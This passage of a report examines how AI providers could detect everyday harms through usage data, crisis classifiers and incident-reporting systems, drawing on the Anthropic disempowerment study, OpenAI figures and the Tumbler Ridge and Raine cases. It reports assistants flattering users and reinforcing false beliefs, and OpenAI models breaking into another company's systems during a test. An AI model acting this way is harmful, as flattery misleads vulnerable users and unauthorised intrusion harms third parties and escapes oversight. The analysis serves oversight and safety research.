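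Signs of actual harm were rarer. The model labeled 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) as actualized reality distortion and 0.018% (roughly 270) as actualized action distortion. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers believe the true rates are higher, because users who regret something may never return to tell Claude. That is likely, but the researchers had checked these labels against only a handful of real examples, so false alarms could have inflated the figures.

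All four amplifying factors were associated with higher rates of disempowerment potential, and the rates mostly rose with the severity of the factor. The share of risky conversations that showed signs of actual disempowerment also rose with severity. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest associations. However, the same model rated both the factors and the outcomes from the same text, so part of the association may come from how it rates emotional conversations.

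### A rise with several explanations

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the problem was growing by applying the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary ones, which it keeps for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

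Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but a new model alone would not explain why the increase continued gradually over several months. People also talked more about risky topics such as relationships, but rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

The mix of people who press the rating buttons may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are disempowering, and 500 of the ratings are complaints about simple failures such as broken code. If a better model halves those failures, 750 ratings remain and the disempowering share rises from 5% to 6.7%, though there are still only 50 disempowering conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. To track a slow harm over years, a provider would need to keep a random sample of conversations,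 or at least their labels, for that long.

The study also treated each conversation in isolation to protect privacy, so it could not identify a user who returned every evening for a month with the same belief. Anthropic acknowledges a similar gap in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time. Account history could fill this gap, but only if the company tracked vulnerable people more closely, which many users would object to.

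### Why harm that users like produces few complaints

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, of all three kinds, than to conversations in general. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them also gave above-average ratings. Ratings were below average only where users had acted or made value judgments in ways they seemed to regret. The result for value judgments is doubtful because the researchers never found a confirmed example to check the label against.

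A thumbs-down is about the easiest complaint anyone can make. It takes one click, needs no knowledge of the law and goes directly to the company responsible. If people don't use it for these conversations, they are very unlikely to fill in a form for an authority. They don't get past the first step in the chain from harm to report described earlier, because they haven't noticed a harm and may even be grateful, like a man who believes that Claude has helped him uncover a plot against him.

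Relying on ratings can therefore direct a provider's attention away from the problem. Suppose 70% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, but 80% of the disempowering ones do. A team that reads only thumbs-down conversations will see 30% of all rated conversations but only 20% of the disempowering ones. OpenAI made a related mistake in April 2025, when users' approval in a trial helped persuade it to release the flattering version of GPT-4o.

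Even users who regret what they did may not complain. Some users in the study blamed Claude ("you made me do stupid things"), but others blamed themselves for ignoring their intuition. The damage was often a quarrel or a break-up, which no authority could do much about.

Users rated whole conversations at a single point in time, without seeing how a more careful assistant would have replied. They may have liked Claude's warmth rather than its agreement. Asking them again a month later would be a better test, but the study had no way to do this.

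Approval also matters for training because developers often train assistants with a preference model, a program that has learned from people's choices to score answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had one of Anthropic's preference models pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random. This preference model had therefore not learned users' apparent preference for such replies, but training with it would not have removed them either.

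### OpenAI's figures on users in crisis

OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. They appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues later built their estimates of unsafe conversations on them. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, which gives the following numbers of people:

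| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up because one person can show several signs. They also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's rates, because OpenAI counted people with at least one worrying message in a week, while Anthropic counted conversations.

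The first two rows measure distress among users. These figures would be much the same even if ChatGPT handled every such conversation perfectly, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are psychotic or suicidal. To learn whether ChatGPT makes such crises more common, researchers would need to know how many to expect among similar people who don't use it, as US authorities did for myocarditis after vaccination. The third row comes closer to measuring a possible effect of ChatGPT, but a lonely person may become attached to it without being worse off.

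OpenAI warns that conversations this rare are hard to count. It has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and small changes in method can affect the result considerably.

OpenAI also estimated that after an update to its GPT-5 model, ChatGPT's replies in real use fell short of the company's standards 65% less often in conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide or self-harm, and about 80% less often in those about emotional reliance. But it published only the reductions, not the rates. A fall from 30% to 10.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both reductions of 65%, so nobody outside the company could calculate how many of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a bad answer.

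Deciding what counts as a bad answer is also difficult. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged more than 1,800 responses from old and new models, and agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If clinicians approve half of all responses, two who guessed at random would agree 50% of the time. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier for the incident trackers, would then be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement. The clinicians did not rate how accurately OpenAI identified the users in distress in this exercise.

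By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). If that is a weekly figure and the October 2025 shares still held, about 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal intent. There is little reason to assume the shares held, since both the model and its users have changed.

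OpenAI cautions that its definitions and tools will evolve, so later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". If the share of users with signs of psychosis rose from 0.07% to 0.10%, users' mental health might have worsened, or the classifier might have become better at detecting those signs. The company could distinguish between these explanations by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations.

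### Catching deliberate misuse

Usage data has been more clearly successful at detecting deliberate misuse of an assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), they used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI banned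 the accounts involved.

The Russian operators had also used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that these reports provided information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI could read the operators' own account of their work, which almost no outside observer could have obtained. The ChatGPT messages alone would still have given an incomplete picture, because the local staff appear to have written much of the centre's published material without AI.

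A provider's data is well suited to detecting such a campaign. The same accounts return to the same subject, their users state their purpose, and some of the results appear in public, where investigators can compare them with the conversations. Once the provider is sure, it can ban the accounts. When an AI gives the wrong notice period, however, the users are thousands of unconnected employers asking an honest question. Their accounts have nothing suspicious in common, and banning them would help nobody, so the provider would have to look for the error in the answers.

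### Conversations that outsiders can study

Independent researchers can study some conversations without a provider's help, because WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are large public collections of real exchanges. Tamkin and colleagues compared both with ordinary use of Claude. WildChat held many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M held more attempts to test what a model could or would do, so neither is a good guide to how often small employers ask about dismissing someone.

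Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. With donated histories, researchers can follow a user across many conversations, which the disempowerment study could not do. They can also question the donors, and Zaman and Garimella asked theirs about age, gender and similar characteristics.

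Zaman and Garimella tested how private such records are once obvious identifiers are removed. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They removed the messages in which users had stated their demographic details, then had a language model guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. The model's guesses were correct for users who fitted its assumptions but wrong for others. Deleting names would therefore not make a provider's logs safe to share with an authority or a university.

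Donors could also be asked what happened after they followed the assistant's advice, information that providers' records most often lack. OpenAI has similarly combined its own research with surveys. For a study of emotional well-being with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to an article on the MIT Media Lab website. A survey can reach people who stopped using the assistant or never pressed a rating button, but like the workplace surveys described earlier, it misses mistakes that nobody has noticed.

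## Whether usage data could give earlier warning

Usage data improves on complaints only if it shows a harm sooner and lets staff tell real cases from false alarms. The conversations must also contain evidence of the harm, and the provider must be willing to look for it and act on it. Lead time, or how much earlier one source shows a harm than another, is the easiest of these to test because the public history of ChatGPT's emotional effects is now well dated.

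### Emotional support on r/ChatGPT

OpenAI has not released its logs from 2024, but users have discussed ChatGPT on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT since the day after its launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 people wrote there between December 2022 and November 2025.

To find topics without choosing them in advance, the researchers converted each post into an embedding and trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each embedding with a few patterns from a larger set. It found 128 patterns. A language model named each one, for example "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy", and then labelled the posts. Finally, the researchers fitted a line to each topic's share of daily posts, allowing the slope to change only on the dates of 12 major model releases.

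Posts about emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares turned upward at the release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024.

Such a turn is easier to see in hindsight, so the researchers also built a monitor, PuLSE, that processes the posts in date order, using only those written up to that point. When its patterns no longer describe new posts well, it learns a new set, which it did three times in three years. A separate test checks whether a chosen topic has grown more than 5% above its earlier average. The test can run every day and still has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

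The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024. That was five and a half months after GPT-4o's release, but about six months before the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users and the first press reports of delusions.

However, the alert was evidence of exposure, not harm. It showed that more people were posting about ChatGPT as a source of support, and about 20% of the posts about therapy described a positive effect. OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance in a document accompanying GPT-4o in August 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a year later that the company had been tracking such use "for the past year or so". The public would therefore have learned more from the alert than OpenAI would.

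The researchers also knew which topic would turn out to matter. Growth of 5% is a low threshold, and posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, so someone in 2024 would have had to decide which alert deserved attention. The therapy test never raised an alert when it used the patterns learned in March 2023, because those patterns represented the topic too poorly.

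Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and they choose what to post. In their paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues accept that the forum cannot show what caused the rise or how common such use was. ChatGPT gained a memory feature in April 2024 and a new voice mode that July, so GPT-4o may not have been the only cause.

OpenAI's own logs would remove most of the sampling problem. The company's economists reported in September 2025 that 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But that share alone would have been a poor guide to how much the subject mattered to users. In the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional use.

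A provider's records could reveal wrong notice periods that would not show up on a forum, because nobody posts about a mistake they haven't noticed. In the earlier illustration, employers asked 10 million questions a year and 10,000 employees lost pay, so at least one answer in 1,000 must have been wrong. If the provider's staff checked a random 5,000 of the roughly 27,000 answers given on an average day against the law, they would expect to find at least five wrong ones, and the chance of finding none would be below 1%. An authority would wait about three months for its third complaint, so the provider could find the problem nearly three months earlier, provided somebody thought of checking notice periods.

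### Accounts flagged before the harm became public

In at least one case, a provider had identified a dangerous user months before the public heard of her. According to DW, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother on 10 February 2026, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

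OpenAI does not dispute the main facts, which its vice president of global policy set out in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account and told no one. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria. The new criteria allow that a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means or time.

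The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Altman later apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI's reasons for not alerting the police remain in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

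Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found this account only after her name became public.

The evidence in *Raine v. OpenAI* is more contested. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the system never stopped a conversation, and it scored a photograph of his preparations, sent shortly before his death, at 0% for self-harm risk. His parents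 learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after he died.

These are the family's allegations. OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also pointed to messages in which he described having had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT. Whatever caused the death, if the counts are right, OpenAI's systems held signs of a crisis about four months before he died and eight months before the lawsuit.

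Both cases are known because somebody died, so they don't show how many similar accounts OpenAI flagged where nothing happened. That number is also needed to judge how well such flags predict violence or suicide. If 10,000 users had written comparable messages about guns in June 2025 and one had gone on to kill someone, referring all 10,000 would have meant referring 9,999 people who had not.

### False alarms and trends

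The same difficulty arises in any search for something rare. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, the share that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT in 2025. A detector has a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it flags 99% of the real cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of everyone else. It finds 693 of the 700 real cases. But it also flags 1% of the other 999,300 users:

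693 + 9,993 = 10,686 people flagged

693 / 10,686 ≈ 6.5%

The positive predictive value is therefore 6.5%, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. At 800 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If each check took a minute, the provider would need more than 3,500 full-time reviewers.

The Raine family's complaint cites an OpenAI claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even if sensitivity and specificity were both 99.8%, only 26% of the people flagged in this example would be real cases. For half of them to be real cases, a detector with 99% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.93%.

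How much false alarms matter depends on what the provider does next. Showing a crisis line number to 15 people to reach the one who needs it barely inconveniences the other 14, but sending the police to all 15 homes would be far more intrusive.

Repeated flags can help. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, both checks would flag 686 real cases and only about 100 other people, raising the positive predictive value to 87%. In practice, mistakes repeat; for example, a novelist writing about suicide will trigger the detector every day for the same innocent reason. A provider should still learn more from a sharp rise in flags, like the one alleged in the Raine case, than from any single message, but it has to follow one person's conversations over time to see the rise.

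Measuring a trend is easier than identifying individuals, because false alarms matter little if they stay constant. Using the same example, the table shows what happens if the number of real cases doubles, and what happens if only the detector's specificity changes, falling from 99% to 98.9%.

| Situation | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Total flagged | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 693 | 9,993 | 10,686 | 6.5% |
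| Real cases double | 1,386 | 9,986 | 11,372 | 12.2% |
| Detector slightly less specific | 693 | 10,992 | 11,685 | 5.9% |

When the real cases double, the total rises by 686. By the square-root rule, a count of this size varies by about 103 by chance, so the provider could detect the rise even though almost nine in ten flags are still false. But if specificity falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the total rises by 999, which looks like an even worse deterioration in users' mental health. This could happen without any change to the detector's software, for example if a popular television series about psychosis prompted enough harmless questions.

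A provider can guard against this by having clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations each month. Among 1,000 flagged users, they would find about 65 real cases at the start and 122 if the real cases had doubled. If the detector had instead become less specific, they would find 59, and multiplying that share by the larger number of flagged users would give roughly 693 real cases, the same as at the start. The sample can't reveal a change in sensitivity, because it contains none of the cases the detector missed. To detect that change, the provider would need the side-by-side comparison of old and new detectors described earlier.

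Changing a test can change a figure just as much. According to the Raine complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI asked it one question at a time, but 73.5% when OpenAI later used multi-turn conversations. The model was the same, but anyone who saw only the percentages could have thought it had become worse.

### What conversations cannot show

Even a perfect detector can find only what the conversation contains. The table lists the main gaps, using the dismissal case from the beginning.

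| Gap | Reason | In the dismissal case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after the chat | Few users return to describe what happened | The provider sees a draft letter, but not whether the owner sent it |
| Harm to other people | They have no account and write no messages | The employee never used the assistant |
| Errors nobody recognised | Neither the user nor the detector knows the right answer | Four weeks looks like a normal notice period |
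| Business traffic | Contracts often limit how long the provider keeps conversations, or forbid it to keep them | A personnel-software vendor may send the owner's question to the model under such a contract |
| Models on users' own machines | The developer receives no data | The owner could ask a downloaded model on the office computer |

A provider could narrow the first gap by asking users a month later how things turned out. But the owner would probably say the letter had worked well, and the provider has no way to reach the employee, the only person who could say otherwise.

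Developers have the least information about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that incidents with these models are hard for developers to observe. They recommend reporting along the whole supply chain, including by companies that adapt a model or build products on it.

American start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customise, according to a report by two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026).

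Companies that run a model on their own servers can keep logs, but this information is spread across many firms that each see a small part of the use. A person who runs a model on a laptop leaves no record with anyone else. Download counts do not show how much a model is used, because one download can serve a single experiment or thousands of conversations.

Open-weight models could also distort the trends that large providers publish. If people who want an uncritical companion moved from ChatGPT to a downloaded model, OpenAI's figures for emotional attachment would fall even if the total number of attached people did not.

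### Reasons not to look or publish

A provider that finds a problem creates evidence that it knew about it. OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account is central to the claim that the company should have called the police, and the Raine family cites its count of 377 flagged messages to argue that OpenAI detected the crisis and failed to act. A company that never scanned its conversations could still be sued for not doing so, but the plaintiffs wouldn't have such records to use against it.

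Reporting rules can add to this reluctance. Under the AI Act, the deadline for reporting a serious incident involving a high-risk system starts when the provider becomes aware of it, so a provider that does not look for incidents has fewer to report. Matias and Zhang similarly argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting incidents.

Publishing also puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. When OpenAI released its estimates of users in crisis, the press could report that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal intent. Reporters had no comparable figures for competitors that released nothing, so OpenAI looked worse for having disclosed more.

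Acting on what the data show can also hurt a provider's business. In August 2025, OpenAI moved users from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a less effusive model. In the following week, 27% of posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. Many people had spent more than a year growing attached to the old model. Acting on an earlier warning would have hurt the business less, which gives providers a commercial reason to look for harm that partly offsets their reasons not to.

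Companies sometimes find problems once they have a reason to search. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's security researchers ran a test without enough safeguards to stop OpenAI's models from compromising another AI company's systems. Matias and Zhang recount that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Those incidents happened in technical systems, where investigators can check what happened more easily than after a conversation about a marriage.

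### The privacy objection

Providers also have a good reason to limit monitoring. People tell chatbots things that they would not tell a doctor or a partner, and most of them have done nothing to justify having their conversations inspected. Among the r/ChatGPT posts about therapy, 3.5% raised privacy concerns, more than twice the share among all posts. Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, warned that human moderation of such conversations would raise privacy concerns, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. Closer monitoring could also make harm harder to detect if it drove suicidal users to stop confiding in the assistant or to switch to a model that nobody monitors.

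Stored conversations can also reach people the user never expected to read them. A California judge has ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations in the lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The public has an obvious interest in what ChatGPT told her. But a later lawsuit may concern a user who harmed no one, and a court can order the release of conversations only if somebody has kept them.

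Bankruptcy is another risk. Character.AI, whose chatbots act as companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. According to Character.AI's announcement, user data will move with the service, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who confided in a companion in 2024 could not have known which company would hold their messages two years later.

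Much of this objection applies to reading and storing an identifiable person's conversations, which a provider does not always need to do. It can publish monthly totals by subject and model version, with error estimates, without disclosing anyone's name. Such totals could have shown the growth in emotional use or a rise in wrong answers about notice periods, but they could not have stopped the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because that would have required a decision about one identifiable person.

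Deleting the text and keeping only the labels would reduce the risk further, but the provider could never apply a better detector to old conversations. This mattered in the r/ChatGPT study, where the first set of patterns missed the rise in therapy and a later set found it in the same posts. Keeping a small random sample of conversations that only a few authorised people could read would preserve some of this ability and expose far fewer users than a complete archive.

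Users can also choose to share a conversation. In what Dai and colleagues call aggregated individual reporting, people report their own experiences with a specific AI product, and the organiser looks for patterns and acts on them. The organiser can be the provider, a customer or an outside body. In one application, healthcare workers reported on an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Such reports can reveal, for example, that a tool tends to make errors when a patient must take medicines on a schedule. A clinician who was at the appointment can supply the correct version, which the tool's logs lack.

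Dai and colleagues imagine ChatGPT users attaching the transcript to their reports, so that their consent covers the text. This would work for users who notice a bad answer and are willing to share it, but less well for the people in the disempowerment study who liked the conversations that misled them.

Another weakness of aggregate figures is that the provider decides what to count and when to publish. OpenAI announced a 65% reduction in unsatisfactory replies without giving the underlying rates, so outsiders can do little with the figure. Independent researchers would need to see the definitions, the denominators and a sample of the labelled conversations, but not users' names. Some checks could run inside the company's own systems, much as insurers run Sentinel's programs on their own records and return only the results. Matias and Zhang also call for strong standards for documenting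 and minimising conflicts of interest, since an evaluator who depends on a provider for access or money has reason to avoid an unwelcome finding.

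## What studies of reporting systems suggest for ordinary AI use

Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have collected reports of mistakes for decades, and AI regulators could copy some of their methods. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The paper describes a reporting system by seven choices its designers make. The table lists these choices and, for each, the option that would probably best suit the case of the employee who lost two weeks' notice pay.

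| Choice | Options | For a wrong notice period |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from mistakes, or holding somebody accountable | Learning, so that the provider corrects the answer for everyone |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Employers, employees and their advisers, to the provider |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Rights |
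| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, actual harm | Near misses as well as harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for users |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing the correction with other providers |

### Lessons from nine industries

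Few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because a pilot who misreads an altitude is unlikely to tell an agency that may fine her. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

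US railways copied this model with much less success. NASA also runs their system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Having a neutral body run the system is therefore not enough to make an industry take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details.

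Who should receive a report also depends on who is making it. The owner who sent the wrong letter is at fault and would be more candid with a neutral body, while the employee, who did nothing wrong, would benefit more from reporting to a regulator that can order a correction.

Mandatory reporting works best for severe, clearly defined events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers with a legal duty to report send about 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a US database on medical products. Vague reporting duties encourage evasion. For example, when US rules did not specify which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety.

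Voluntary reports can cover less serious events, including near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Near misses could be even more useful for detecting diffuse harm. An employer who believes the assistant's answer of four weeks won't know there is anything to report, but one who already knows that the law requires six weeks will spot the mistake and ignore the advice. A report from the second employer would reveal the same wrong answer that is costing other firms' employees money.

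Fear of the consequences discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. According to Wei and Heim, such fears persist even in anonymous systems, and anonymity makes it hard or impossible to ask the reporter for details. With an AI assistant, the most important detail is the conversation, so an anonymous system seems a worse choice than a confidential one, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name but keeps it private.

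Wei and Heim also cite a European Commission poll on where consumers report problems with products. It found that 81% had gone to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. That supports putting the reporting channel inside the assistant.

Reporting rates can be very high in favourable conditions. One study estimated that US aviation systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike is easy to recognise, and the people who notice it are trained staff with several places to report it. Harm from a chat assistant is harder to recognise, and users have neither the training nor the choice of places to report it.

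### Aggregated individual reporting

Aggregated individual reporting, the organised collection of people's own experiences with one AI system, depends heavily on who runs it. Dai and colleagues compare three kinds of organiser:

| Organiser | Advantage | What it can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when each version changed and can gather more data | Restore an earlier version | May ignore or hide the findings |
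| A customer, such as a hospital | Sees the tool in use | Change its own guidelines and press the supplier | Does not control the product |
| An outsider, such as a charity or authority | Is independent | Publicise the problem or take legal action | Knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

A report can cover a single answer or a pattern over weeks, such as a chatbot repeatedly telling somebody's partner that he is a "chosen one". It may include the transcript, the date, the reporter's circumstances, how serious the problem seems and what the system should have done. If a chatbot gave someone the wrong notice period, the correct figure would be the most useful part of the report, because staff could then search other conversations for the same mistake.

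People who never used the system can also report harm, which matters for those whom news-based records leave out. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children from three public trackers and finds that every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that none contained a child's own account.

An organiser who already suspects a particular harm can run a statistical test for it, like the one for over-represented groups described earlier, and act if the result is positive. This limits false alarms but finds only harms the organiser thought to test for. Alternatively, software can group free-text reports by meaning for staff to read. This may reveal harms nobody expected, but someone then has to judge when a group is large or serious enough to act on.

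Outsiders have had some success with similar projects. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything.

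FairFare is a closer parallel to the missing notice pay. It gathers pay data from rideshare drivers, who could not show individually that they were underpaid. According to Dai and colleagues, its statistics influenced legislation and helped drivers organise. But such projects often depend on grants, and UberCheats, a praised browser extension, no longer exists.

### What doctors reported about an AI note-taker

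The best worked example comes from a large US hospital system where doctors could choose to use an AI scribe, a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that doctors left between June 2024 and October 2025 inside one such product, made by the company Abridge.

| Measure | Number |
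|---|---|
| Appointments | 50,123 |
| Doctors using the tool | 470 |
| Doctors who left any comment | 55 (12%) |
| Comments | 467 (0.93% of appointments) |
| Comments left after removing those unrelated to safety | 390 |
| Comments grouped under medication errors | 72 (18.5% of the 390) |

The medication comments described misspelt drug names, wrong doses and incomplete instructions, for example on how to reduce a dose gradually. There was one such comment for every 700 appointments. If the doctors were right, the tool made medication errors at least that often, but the true rate could be much higher. The other 415 doctors may have seen no mistakes, or may have corrected them without telling anyone.

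A few doctors dominated the comments. One wrote 151, almost a third. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often, so they do not show that the tool was especially bad at sleep medicine.

The researchers then kept at most ten comments per doctor and grouped them again. Of the 101 remaining comments, 21 (about 21%) concerned medication. This is close to the original 18.5%, so the medication problem does not seem to depend on a few doctors who commented often.

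In a separate survey, 279 doctors who used this or other AI scribes gave mixed answers. Some complained of invented diagnoses, while others said the tool prevented mistakes they would have made by typing and listening at once. The researchers therefore treat the comments as signs that safety problems exist and do not use them to measure the risk.

The hospital had two advantages that most workplaces lack. Its doctors knew what the notes should say, and the hospital knew how many appointments had taken place. An association of small employers could collect similar reports from its members, but it would need someone who knows employment law to check the answers.

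### Rules written for the largest developers

Laws on AI incidents mostly apply to developers that use enormous computing power. Matias and Zhang, who work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that computing thresholds cannot account for AI agents. They would instead consider how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. To show what smaller systems can do, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a self-spreading program) that adapts to each device.

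Where a model is used is the most helpful of these criteria for everyday harm. A small model that thousands of payroll offices rely on could cost employees more money than a huge model that few offices use.

Even the largest developers do not always have to report serious incidents. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the test mentioned earlier. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, notes that California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

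The brief recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases, more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions, rules on the data that developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure developers fix the problem. Finally, it recommends piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

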